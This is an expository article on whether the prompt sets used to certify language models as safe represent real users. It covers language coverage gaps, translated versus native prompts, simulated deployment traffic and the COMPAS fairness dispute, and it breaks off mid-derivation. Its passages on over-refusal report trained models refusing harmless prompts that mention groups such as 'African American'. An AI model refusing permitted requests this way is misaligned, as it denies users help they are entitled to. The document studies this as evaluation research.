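# Representativeness of the datasets used to certify language models as safe

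## What a safety test set is meant to represent

A safety test set is a fixed collection of prompts or conversations that developers and outside testers run through a language model to count how often it responds harmfully. These counts inform decisions about whether to release the model. The test set is meant to represent a target population, which consists of the users, requests and situations the model will encounter after release. If it represents them poorly, the rate of harmful responses in public use can differ greatly from the rate measured in testing. A low overall rate can also hide a much higher rate among some users, such as people who write in a less common language.

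### From prompt to decision

To evaluate a model, testers write prompts by hand, generate them with another model or draw them from logs of real conversations. They send each prompt to the model being tested, and a human or an automated judge (a language model or classifier) labels the response, in the simplest case as safe or unsafe. The unsafe-response rate is the share of test prompts whose responses are labeled unsafe. Developers often publish the share labeled safe instead, so a score of 0.98 means that 2% of responses were labeled unsafe.

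*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues) ran 24 models of the GPT-4o generation through five public test sets. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 prompts that almost anyone would call harmful, HarmBench has 321, and AnthropicRedTeam has 38,961 attempts to provoke bad behaviour. A language model scored the responses on four of the five sets. The fifth, BBQ, is a multiple-choice test of social bias.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks and treats each one as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In safety testing, the phenomenon is harmful behaviour in deployment, and the test items are a sample from a far larger set of things people might type. Only 17% of the benchmarks reviewed used any random sampling, while 27% used convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data was at hand. Most of these benchmarks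 measure abilities other than safety, but the same problem applies to safety tests. The paper gives the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to how the model handles large numbers.

Justifying a model's release from its unsafe-response rate takes an argument. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation write such arguments down as safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes doing the same for language models. A safety case lays out the evidence and reasoning for believing that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Typically the developer prepares it, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide on release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition that ties the claim to "a given application in a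 given operating environment". Under either definition, a low unsafe-response rate is good evidence only to the extent that the test prompts resemble that environment.

Language models have no single official safety certificate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, has called the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to give confident assurance that a system is safe. "Safety certification" therefore has to cover several kinds of decision or public statement that rest on test results and amount to "safe enough to deploy". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) notes that developers, the firms that deploy their systems and outside providers can all do this work. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject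 the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

Outside checks are still being developed. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before deployment (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). By December, they and three other companies had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the year (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

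### Two errors, and two ways for a group to be involved

A model that refused every request would never give an unsafe response, but it would be useless. Testers therefore also measure over-refusal, which Anthropic's safety report on the models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 defines as "refusing to respond to benign prompts". They need harmful requests to measure unsafe responses, and harmless requests, especially those that look harmful at first glance, to measure over-refusal. XSTest, the remaining test set in HELM Safety, includes both kinds among its 450 prompts for this reason. Making a model more cautious tends to reduce unsafe responses but increase over-refusal, so it is easy to improve either figure alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and shows Astra scoring higher than earlier models on both.

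Both errors can affect some groups of people more than others. A user group is one that the person asking belongs to, and a target group is one that the request or response is about. Minors are the user group when a 15-year-old asks how to lose weight fast, but only the target group when a parent asks the same thing on a child's behalf.

Tests of how a model treats target groups, the people prompts are about, reveal little about how it treats user groups, the people who write the prompts, and vice versa. BBQ presents short scenarios about people in classes that US anti-discrimination law protects, and checks whether the model's answers show bias against them. A model with a good BBQ score may still serve members of those classes worse when they are the users. OpenAI's tests for users under 18 deal with a user group. They cover six areas, including self-harm and eating disorders, and OpenAI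 ran them with its protections for teenagers switched on. Those protections apply to users whom OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18. Identifying a user's group is difficult in practice because a prompt seldom states who wrote it, although its language is visible.

### How the mix of groups sets the overall rate

Divide the target population into groups that do not overlap, such as languages or age bands. For each group $g$, let $w_g$ be its share of requests in deployment and $r_g$ the model's unsafe-response rate on those requests. The overall rate in deployment is the sum over groups of share times rate:

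$$R = \sum_g w_g\, r_g$$

A test set has shares of its own, $v_g$, so it yields $T = \sum_g v_g r_g$. Even if it measures every group's rate perfectly, it misses the deployed rate by

$$R - T = \sum_g (w_g - v_g)\, r_g$$

A hypothetical model responds unsafely to 1% of requests in English and 10% in a second language. If the test set is 95% English and 5% second-language, the model's overall unsafe rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%. If 60% of requests in deployment are in English and 40% are in the second language, the rate there is 0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 10% = 4.6%, more than three times as high. This gap of 3.15 percentage points arises even if every prompt is well written and every response is judged correctly. It equals the 35-point error in the second language's share multiplied by the 9-point difference between the two unsafe rates. If the model failed equally often in both languages,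 the language mix would not affect the overall rate.

The wrong mix of requests can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose another model fails on 2% of English requests and 4% of second-language ones. Its failure rate on the test set is 2.1%, which looks worse than the first model's 1.45%. In deployment, its failure rate would be 2.8%, compared with 4.6% for the first model.

A tester can correct the overall score by putting the deployment shares into the first formula as weights, but only with the result for each group. Even the correct 4.6% applies to neither group, since the rate is 1% for English speakers and 10% for the others. Reweighting also assumes that the prompts within each group are typical of that group. If the second-language prompts are translations of English ones, the 10% may be wrong for what speakers of that language really ask.

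The groups in the formula can equally be kinds of request, and there the effect of the mix can be huge. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives harassment results from two sources. On prompts that OpenAI chose because earlier models handled them badly, GPT-5.5 scored 0.822, a failure rate of about 18%. On conversations broadly representative of recent ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of the model's turns would break its harassment policy, some 300 times fewer. If difficult prompts like those in the first set caused every violation, they would need to make up only about 0.3% of traffic to produce the second figure. Neither number is wrong. (The second also leaves out guard models, the separate classifiers that flag or block harmful content, so OpenAI expects the rate users meet to be lower still.)

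### Three meanings of "representative"

Statisticians have complained about the word "representative" for decades. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) cites a 1979 survey by William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller that found six usages of the word, one of which was to assert that data are representative without giving a reason. Three meanings matter for safety tests.

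The first sense is a miniature, in which each group has the same share of the test set as of the target population. This is the sense that makes $T$ equal $R$. The second is coverage, which requires at least one item from every relevant group, in any proportion. The third requires enough items from each group to measure that group's rate. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) describes a similar sense for training data, where "representative" can mean enough data to predict accurately for members of all relevant groups. Many authors treat coverage and sufficient numbers as the same, but a single prompt is enough to cover a group and gives almost no information about its rate.

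Suppose three languages account for 90%, 9.5% and 0.5% of requests, and a tester can afford 1,000 prompts.

| Prompts in each language | Matches deployment shares | Includes every language | Enough to measure each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 / 95 / 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 905 / 95 / 0 | Nearly | No | No |
| 990 / 5 / 5 | No | Yes | No |
| 334 / 333 / 333 | No | Yes | Yes, unless failures are rare |

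The test set in the first row matches the deployment shares, so its overall failure rate needs no correction. But if the model fails on 10% of requests in the smallest language, the five prompts in that language will show no failures 59% of the time. The set in the last row gives a usable rate for each language, but its average is misleading unless it is reweighted. When the total number of prompts is fixed, using more of them to measure a small group moves the set further from the deployment shares. Adding attributes makes this worse. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite an attempt to balance the demographics of ImageNet, a large image collection, that could handle only one attribute at a time because combinations such as race and gender left too few images in each group.

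Among 108 papers that introduced datasets at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found that 61% appealed to coverage and 14% to the idea of a miniature of the population, while 9% simply asserted that their data was representative. Coverage is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't justify treating the average score as a forecast of how a model will behave in deployment.

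Matching the shares requires knowing them. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. Before release, the population does not yet exist. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) lists the difficulty of projecting how people will use or misuse a system among the obstacles to outside assessment.

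The nearest substitute for a new model's future traffic is the previous model's traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses it. OpenAI samples user messages uniformly from recent ChatGPT conversations, keeps each conversation up to the sampled message, and has the unreleased model write the next response. An automated judge with fixed instructions labels the responses, which gives a predicted rate for each kind of misbehaviour. After release, the same judge labels real traffic so that the predictions can be checked. Predictions from recent traffic were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 for predictions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024.

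That is decent evidence that prompts closer to deployment give better forecasts, though WildChat's conversations are older than current traffic and come from different users, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and less from changes in what people asked. The sample also leaves out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve models, so it represents only part of the population.

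### Why tests of rare harms depart from typical use

A small sample that mirrors real use is close to useless for measuring the gravest harms. Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A representative sample of 1 million would miss it about 90% of the time, and the tester would record a rate of zero. Testers therefore collect prompts that made earlier models fail, or have people and other models attack the new one. The resulting rates show how the model behaves on prompts chosen to make it fail, and OpenAI warns readers of the Astra card not to take its results for under-18s as estimates of how often such failures occur in typical use.

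A tester can deliberately skew a test set and still estimate the overall failure rate without bias if they know how strong the skew was. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where failure is likely, then correcting for it by reweighting, as in the two-language example. Survey researchers do this routinely. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe a study of suicide attempts in which the US survey oversampled Black people, Hispanic people and adults aged 18 to 24, and the researchers then weighted the answers to match the national population.

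Prompts that testers pick because they are hard have no such weights, and their scores are weak guides even to the direction of change. Williams and colleagues examined kinds of disallowed content whose real frequency had changed by at least half between one model and the next. OpenAI's hard prompts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 54% of cases, barely better than chance, compared with 92% for simulated traffic. But simulated traffic can miss failures that arise when a new model can do things its predecessor could not, because old conversations may contain no request that would expose them, and no weighting can make up for a situation missing from the sample.

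## Which languages, groups and situations safety test sets cover

Most of what outsiders know about the contents of safety test sets comes from reviews of public datasets. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues reviewed 144 such datasets, published between June 2018 and December 2024, and found that 113 (78.5%) were entirely in English. Ten were entirely in Chinese, and Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French had one each. The other 16 combined English with at least one more language. The dataset with the most languages covered 106, through automatic translation from English.

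Few of the prompts came from people using a chatbot for their own purposes. Humans wrote about half of the datasets by hand, but the writers were mostly the researchers who published them. For 26 datasets, the researchers wrote sentence templates and filled in the blanks. Language models generated all the text in 21 of the 102 datasets released in 2023 and 2024. The share of new datasets that took some or all of their items from older ones rose from 10 of 43 in 2023 to 34 of 59 in 2024.

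Developers used little of this material when they announced their models. Röttger and colleagues checked the release documents of 29 models near the top of a public leaderboard in July 2024 and found results on only 14 open datasets, six of which appeared in one release each. The five most popular dated from 2020 or 2022, although more than two-thirds of the 144 datasets were newer.

A more recent catalogue, *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), shows a similar pattern, with 165 of its 195 safety benchmarks (85%) classed as English-only. The two catalogues cover somewhat different kinds of dataset, so the higher share is not evidence that the proportion of English-only tests is growing. Solanke also classes 137 of the code repositories as stale, which suggests that nobody is updating many of these tests.

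Research outside English is also uneven. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 studies whose datasets cover 111 languages. Chinese appears in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18, while Burmese, Nyanja and Tagalog each appear in one. About 90% of the datasets include a language from the class with the most digital resources, and under 8% include one from the class with the fewest. A single dataset covers 107 languages, so the total of 111 doesn't show how many languages researchers have tested carefully.

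### A closer look at Hausa, Swahili and French

A dataset in 14 languages may be carefully built in one and thin in another. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, therefore audited the data in each language separately. They chose Hausa to represent languages with few digital resources, Swahili those with a moderate amount and French those with many. Researchers disagree about how to classify Swahili, which would be grouped with Hausa if judged by its share of web text.

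For every slice, the auditors filled in the same 31 fields, which record the dataset's identity and languages, how its creators produced the items, which harms it covers, who labelled the items, whether a native speaker reviewed them, its format and size, its licence and availability, and the reasons for each judgement. The auditors checked their entries against the methods section and tables of the original paper, then the repository, then the released files. These checks revealed problems that the abstracts don't show. TukaBench, a set of African-language prompts meant to make models break their rules, has 986 Hausa items according to its paper, but its creators had released only 300. Some datasets' creators wrote the prompts in English, translated them by machine and had native speakers edit the result, although the descriptions imply that native speakers composed them.

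The auditors count a dataset that covers two of the languages as one dataset and two slices. They exclude studies that rerun existing prompts without releasing new data. When researchers merge and relabel older collections, the auditors count the result once and do not count the older items again. This gives 20 datasets and 25 slices from 21 resources, with seven slices in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French. One of the Hausa slices comes from NaijaOffens, whose creators advertised 17,150 labelled tweets but never released them. Onuoha and colleagues describe this slice as dropped but still include it in their totals.

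Many of the slices are collections of labelled social-media posts, which can test whether a classifier recognises hate speech but not how a chatbot responds. Going by the formats in the audit, three of the seven Hausa slices contain prompts, dialogues or tasks to give a model, compared with five of ten in Swahili and seven of eight in French. The only prompts originally written in Hausa are 14 probes by a single author, which no other native speaker reviewed. The largest comparable French set has about 900 purpose-written prompts.

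The audit's best evidence of unequal quality comes from UbuntuGuard, a 2026 benchmark that used the same process for Hausa and Swahili. It started from the same expert-written English questions, used the same models to generate policy documents and dialogues, and translated everything by machine. One native speaker per language checked 20 sampled pairs. An automatic metric then scored the translations, with a pass mark of 70. The policy documents scored 93.30 in Swahili and 66.37 in Hausa, and UbuntuGuard released the Hausa documents anyway. The dialogues scored 96.99 in Swahili and 93.31 in Hausa, so the metric does not simply score Hausa lower, and the problem seems to lie in translating structured policy text. This is one pipeline and one metric, with no French for comparison, but it does show that the same process can produce better data in one language than in another.

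The next table gives the best data the auditors found for each of six harms. "Native" means people wrote or collected the items in that language. "Adapted" means translators changed cultural details as well as words.

| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted | Native |
| Extremism | None | Native, in part | Translated |
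| Sexual content | Translated | Adapted | Native |
| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated | Native | Translated |

Neither Hausa nor Swahili has any native data on self-harm or sexual content, and Hausa has no self-harm data of any kind. People tend to discuss these subjects through hints and euphemism, so a translated English prompt may sound nothing like a Hausa speaker in distress. A shortage of resources cannot fully explain the gaps. Swahili has native misinformation data because researchers collected Swahili tweets around an election, while French has none.

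Swahili also has less data than its ten slices suggest. AfriHate's Swahili slice consists of relabelled items from three older collections, and another team merged the same three into a political hate-speech set of 101,014 items, so four of the ten slices draw on one pool of tweets. Counting the merged set as new would roughly quadruple the apparent amount of Swahili data. A developer who tested a model on two of these slices would not have two independent results. French has a milder version of this problem, since several of its benchmarks use prompts translated from the same English pool.

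In the audit, a single annotator graded how severe the gaps in each slice were, and the team reviewed only the doubtful cases together. They did not measure whether a second annotator would have agreed, although the paper criticises other datasets for the same omission. They also found datasets by following citations and expect to have missed some. These weaknesses have little effect on the UbuntuGuard scores, the missing files or the reused tweets, which anyone can check. The finding about self-harm and sexual content is less certain, because one overlooked dataset could overturn it.

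### Translated, adapted and native prompts

Translation is the cheapest way to extend a test set to more languages. MultiJail, for example, has 315 harmful English prompts and human translations of them into nine other languages. Because the requests are the same in every language, differences in scores are hard to attribute to the content. But *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) points out that translated sets keep the selection of harms their English-speaking authors had in mind.

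Translation errors seem to have little effect, on average, on the results of such tests. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran MultiJail on 61 model configurations. For each prompt and language, they estimated how much harder the prompt was to handle safely than its English difficulty and the language's general effect would predict. Translation quality explained about 1% of the variation in this gap. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) also rejects translation error as an explanation for differences between languages, based on automatic scores and native speakers' ratings of 50 prompts per language.

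Individual translated prompts can still be seriously flawed. Zhang and colleagues traced some of the largest gaps to severe mistranslations. Native speakers also identified prompts that were translated flawlessly but relied on a concept or cultural setting foreign to the language. A translated prompt can even fail to measure safety. One model described in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) would reproduce English song lyrics on request but not Yoruba ones, which looks like good behaviour but happened because the model could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics.

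The same note treats its failure rates on machine-translated prompts as a lower bound because, it argues, guard models built around English do much worse on fully localised African prompts. That claim is plausible but too strong, since the mistranslations Zhang and colleagues found made models look less safe. Translation errors can therefore raise or lower a measured failure rate.

Several teams have tried to keep the convenience of translation while adding local content. Translators for *IndicSafe* (2026), a South Asian benchmark, were told to aim for cultural equivalence and to preserve the intent and tone of the harmful request. Reviewers then checked 50 to 100 prompts per language. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AFRIGUARD*, went further by starting from local situations. They had the model Grok 3 write scenarios in English for specific countries, and three people from each country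 judged whether these were plausible and culturally authentic. Grok 3 then wrote two safe and two unsafe prompts per scenario. These were machine-translated, and native speakers corrected the translations. This gave about 1,000 test prompts in each of ten African languages, whereas earlier sets typically had a few hundred. Because the prompts were still written in English first, the idioms missing from the self-harm data could be missing here too.

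Prompts that native speakers write from scratch come closest to what speakers would ask, but they make languages harder to compare. If a model fails on 8% of native Hausa prompts and 3% of native French ones, it may be worse in Hausa, or the Hausa prompts may be harder. LinguaSafe, which mixes translated, adapted and native prompts in 12 languages, has this problem because its native prompts have no matching versions in the other languages. Translations are better for testing whether a model treats the same request differently across languages, but estimating how often it will fail for Hausa speakers requires prompts from Hausa speakers.

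### What a prompt asks for, and whom it targets

Nearly all of these datasets sort prompts by type of harm, such as theft, self-harm or hate speech. These categories often come from rules about what a model should refuse. Azime and colleagues, for instance, drew theirs from an existing jailbreak benchmark and the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. Such rules are mostly lists of forbidden acts and content. A policy against hateful content applies whether the target is Muslim or deaf, so enforcing it requires only the label "hate speech".

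A safety category label is not enough to compare groups. Krasnodębska and colleagues propose a common set of safety categories based on the studies they reviewed. Their discrimination category covers race, gender, ethnicity, religion, age, sexual orientation, disability and socioeconomic status. To see how a model handles prompts about disabled people, a tester needs a second label on each prompt that names the target. Some datasets have one. AfriHate records the attribute that a hateful post attacks, and many bias tests put different groups into the same template.

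Missing harm categories would matter less if a model's behaviour in one category predicted its behaviour in the rest. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this using factor analysis, which looks for common patterns behind many scores. Configurations that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused the others. The pattern was strong on MultiJail but only just passed the team's threshold on XSafety, another translated set. Even a strong correlation would only help testers rank models, not work out how often a given model fails on Hausa self-harm prompts that nobody has written.

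An uneven mix of groups can also affect what models learn. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audited Helpful and Harmless, a preference dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. Each item pairs two responses to a conversation and records which one a crowdworker preferred. The dataset is used mainly for training, and developers had trained more than 200 models on it by the time of the audit. It has also been used to build test sets. Röttger and colleagues list a later safety dataset, QHarm, that consists entirely of items from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

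Crowdworkers asked a model for assistance in the helpful part of the dataset and tried to provoke harmful responses in the harmless part. Chehbouni and colleagues searched the prompts for 50 identity terms and found that "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmless part, while "old", "young" and "American" were more common in the helpful part. They trained three small models on the data and tested them on prompts about discrimination, inserting each of the 50 terms in turn. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the safe-to-answer prompts with "African American" and 88% of those with "Hispanic", compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older".

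To test whether the identity terms caused the over-refusal, the researchers removed every conversation whose prompt contained one and retrained the models. Over-refusal on the XSTest prompts fell from 34% to 23% for GPT-2 and from 26% to 21% for OPT, but rose from 16% to 17% for Pythia. The imbalance therefore seems to be one of several causes. The researchers chose models that were already old in 2024 because they wanted ones without much earlier safety training, so these results don't show how often current models refuse.

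The researchers read about 4,200 of the responses that crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful, and judged only 11.8% acceptable. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model failed to give a sensible answer, and 43.7% were harmful but better than the alternative. Only one researcher labelled each response, so the exact shares are uncertain, but anyone who reused these preferences as gold labels for "safe" would be wrong in a large share of cases. The dataset also has no severity labels, so a question about alphabet soup counts the same as one about violent crime.

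### Conversations, agents and overlooked users

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 68% use single-turn exchanges, in which the model sees one message and gives one response. Real conversations run longer, and a user may reveal a risk gradually. For content safety in Hausa and Swahili, all the multi-turn dialogues in the language-slice audit come from UbuntuGuard, which is synthetic and machine-translated. Onuoha and colleagues connect this to a 2026 study in which single-turn attacks in African languages had mostly stopped working while multi-turn attacks still succeeded. They do not claim that the scarcity of multi-turn data caused this weakness, since developers may have neglected such data because nobody had yet shown that the weakness existed.

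Chat tests also miss harms that arise when a model acts. An agent, meaning a model that can use tools such as email or a file system, may delete a file or send money before anyone can filter its output. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogued 40 agent benchmarks and ran 12 models through four of them. The four rankings barely agreed, scoring 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical order), so a model that does well on one agent test may do badly on another.

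Testing a language in one of these settings does not replace testing it in the other. Kenya's AI safety institute contributed 156 Kiswahili tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information to an international exercise on agents. Onuoha and colleagues regard the tasks as serious work, but none falls under the six harms in the table above. Someone who heard that a national institute had tested safety in Kiswahili could easily assume that the tests covered those harms.

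The text also comes from a narrow range of sources. All but one of the native Hausa and Swahili slices draw on Twitter, whereas the French ones also include Wikipedia discussion pages and web text. People write tweets for an audience, so there is little reason to expect tweets to resemble private requests to a chatbot. Twitter data also leaves out people who don't post.

General safety benchmarks often include prompts about crimes against children, but *YouthSafe* (2025) found none that systematically tested the risks of young people's own use of chatbots. *SproutBench* (2025) lists grooming, over-reliance on AI and copying dangerous pranks among the risks that tests designed around adults overlook. Newer test sets address this gap. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and Afroogh, 2025) has separate prompts for ages 7 to 12 and 13 to 17. KIDBench, the test set in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the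 Age of AI* (2026), uses prompts that people wrote based on public observations, to avoid using children's private data. That is sensible, but it leaves open how closely the prompts match what children type.

Yu and colleagues built a small test set of mental-health conversations with simulated US teenagers. To try to match the real population, they used a national survey of young people to estimate how common each problem is. Some of the simulated teenagers state the problem outright, while others hint at it, present it as fiction or reveal it over several messages. However, the survey doesn't measure how often teenagers raise these problems with a chatbot.

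Disability and dialect get much less attention in these reviews. Disability appears mainly as one item in a list of possible targets, which doesn't show how well a model serves disabled users. Krasnodębska and colleagues had to count Brazilian and European Portuguese together, and likewise the regional varieties of English, because many papers do not say which variety they tested. None of the Hausa slices uses Ajami, the Arabic-derived script in which some people write the language. The African data is ahead of the French data in covering messages that mix languages. Four of the Hausa and Swahili slices deliberately include them, and none of the French ones does.

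### What public datasets leave out

All these reviews count public data, but developers also have private test sets. Of the 29 model releases that Röttger and colleagues examined, 16 reported safety results, and 11 of those 16 used undisclosed proprietary datasets, three of them exclusively. Private test sets have an advantage, because published prompts can end up in a model's training data and make its score meaningless. They can also be closer to actual use. OpenAI, for example, replays recent ChatGPT conversations through unreleased models. Gaps in the public data therefore do not prove that a developer has failed to test in Hausa or with prompts from teenagers.

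They don't prove the opposite either, and outsiders cannot check a dataset that the developer keeps secret. Outside testers mostly have to use public datasets, as HELM Safety did for all five of its test sets.

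## How error rates are compared across groups in criminal justice

A tester who has separate results for each group must still decide which errors to compare. The best-known dispute over that choice began in May 2016, when journalists published an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The journalists called the score biased against Black defendants and its developer disagreed, although both used the same data and did the arithmetic correctly.

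### ProPublica's audit

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, comes from Northpointe, now called equivant. Defendants answer a questionnaire when they are booked into jail, and the software turns some of the answers into a risk score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the 137 items COMPAS collects concern a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score.

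Broward County in Florida used COMPAS scores mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, its reporters kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to criminal records up to April 2016. They counted a defendant as having reoffended if police arrested the person again within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. They treated any score above "low" as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

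Each defendant then falls into one of four cells, depending on the prediction and the outcome. These are the counts for the 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants whom the reporters could follow for two years:

| | Black, rated low | Black, rated medium or high | White, rated low | White, rated medium or high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,139 | 349 |
| New arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 461 | 505 |

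ProPublica calculated error rates separately for defendants who were arrested again and those who were not. Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had wrongly flagged 805, a false positive rate of 45%. Of the 1,901 with a new arrest, it had rated 532 as low risk, a false negative rate of 28%. For white defendants, the false positive rate was 23% and the false negative rate was 48%. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were therefore almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were more likely to have been rated low risk. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) gives the same four rates and adds the recorded reoffending rates, which were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

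*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports an important error in the two-year datasets behind those last two figures, which makes them less reliable than they look. Most later papers use the published counts anyway, and so do the calculations below.

### The developer's reply

In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe rejected the charge of racial bias by appealing to predictive parity, which means that a flag is equally likely to be correct whichever group the flagged person belongs to. The same table, read down its columns, shows that COMPAS flagged 2,174 Black defendants, of whom 1,369 (63%) had a new arrest, and 854 white defendants, of whom 505 (59%) did, so a flag was, if anything, slightly more reliable for Black defendants.

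Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, defended the score on similar grounds. They checked its calibration, meaning whether people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in every group. Within each risk band, reoffending rates for white and Black defendants were fairly close: 29% and 35% in the low band, 53% and 56% in the medium band, and 73% and 75% in the high band.

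COMPAS does much worse on this standard when the groups are men and women. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) found that women in Broward County with a score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, compared with more than 60% for men. A woman with a 7 was about as risky as a man with a 5. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county did not use it.

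Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had tested the scale on people awaiting trial, when Northpointe had designed it for people on probation. This is a fair criticism of Broward County but a weak one of the audit, since the county was using the scale on people awaiting trial. Flores and colleagues also complained that ProPublica had merged the medium and high bands. The reporters had repeated the analysis counting only "high" as a flag, and found false positive rates of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, a larger ratio than with the bands merged.

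### Why the two standards conflict

An equation connects the error rates with predictive parity. Let $p$ be the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. Let FPR and FNR be the false positive and false negative rates, and let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of flags that are correct.

In a group of $N$ people, $Np$ reoffend, and the score correctly flags $Np(1-\mathrm{FNR})$ of them. Because a share PPV of all flags is correct, there are $(1-\mathrm{PPV})/\mathrm{PPV}$ wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying gives the number of wrong flags:

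$$Np\,(1-\mathrm{FNR})\,\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}$$

The false positive rate is this number divided by the $N(1-p)$ people who do not reoffend:

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

This is Chouldechova's identity. It holds for any yes-or-no flag, including a language model's refusals. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot also have the same FPR and the same FNR. The COMPAS counts give these values:

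| | $p/(1-p)$ | $(1-\mathrm{PPV})/\mathrm{PPV}$ | $1-\mathrm{FNR}$ | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1.06 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 45% |
| White defendants | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 23% |

Chouldechova's 2017 revision of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* calls the error rate gaps that ProPublica found "a direct consequence" of predictive parity and unequal base rates. This is slightly too strong, because those two conditions guarantee some gap but don't determine its size. The difference in base rates alone would make the Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white rate. The actual ratio is 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who did reoffend (72%, against 52% of white defendants who did).

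A developer can choose which quantity to leave unequal, but each choice has a drawback. If flags must be correct 59% of the time in both groups and the Black false positive rate must fall to the white level of 23%, the score would miss about 68% of Black defendants who reoffend, up from 28%. If instead both error rates for Black defendants matched those for white defendants, a flag would be correct about 70% of the time for a Black defendant and 59% for a white one, so a judge would have reason to read the same flag differently depending on race. Chouldechova thinks this second option may be preferable in some cases and notes that a developer can achieve it by setting different cutoffs for the two groups.

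*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a related result for scores that are probabilities, with no cutoff. The first of its three fairness conditions is that the score is calibrated within each group, so that about 30% of the people with a 30% score reoffend. The second is that people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and they can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

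Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, give a simple geometric proof. Let $a$ be the average score of people who do not reoffend, and let $b$ be how far the average score of those who do falls short of 1. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate, so $(1-p)a + p(1-b) = p$, which simplifies to

$$b = \frac{1-p}{p}\,a$$

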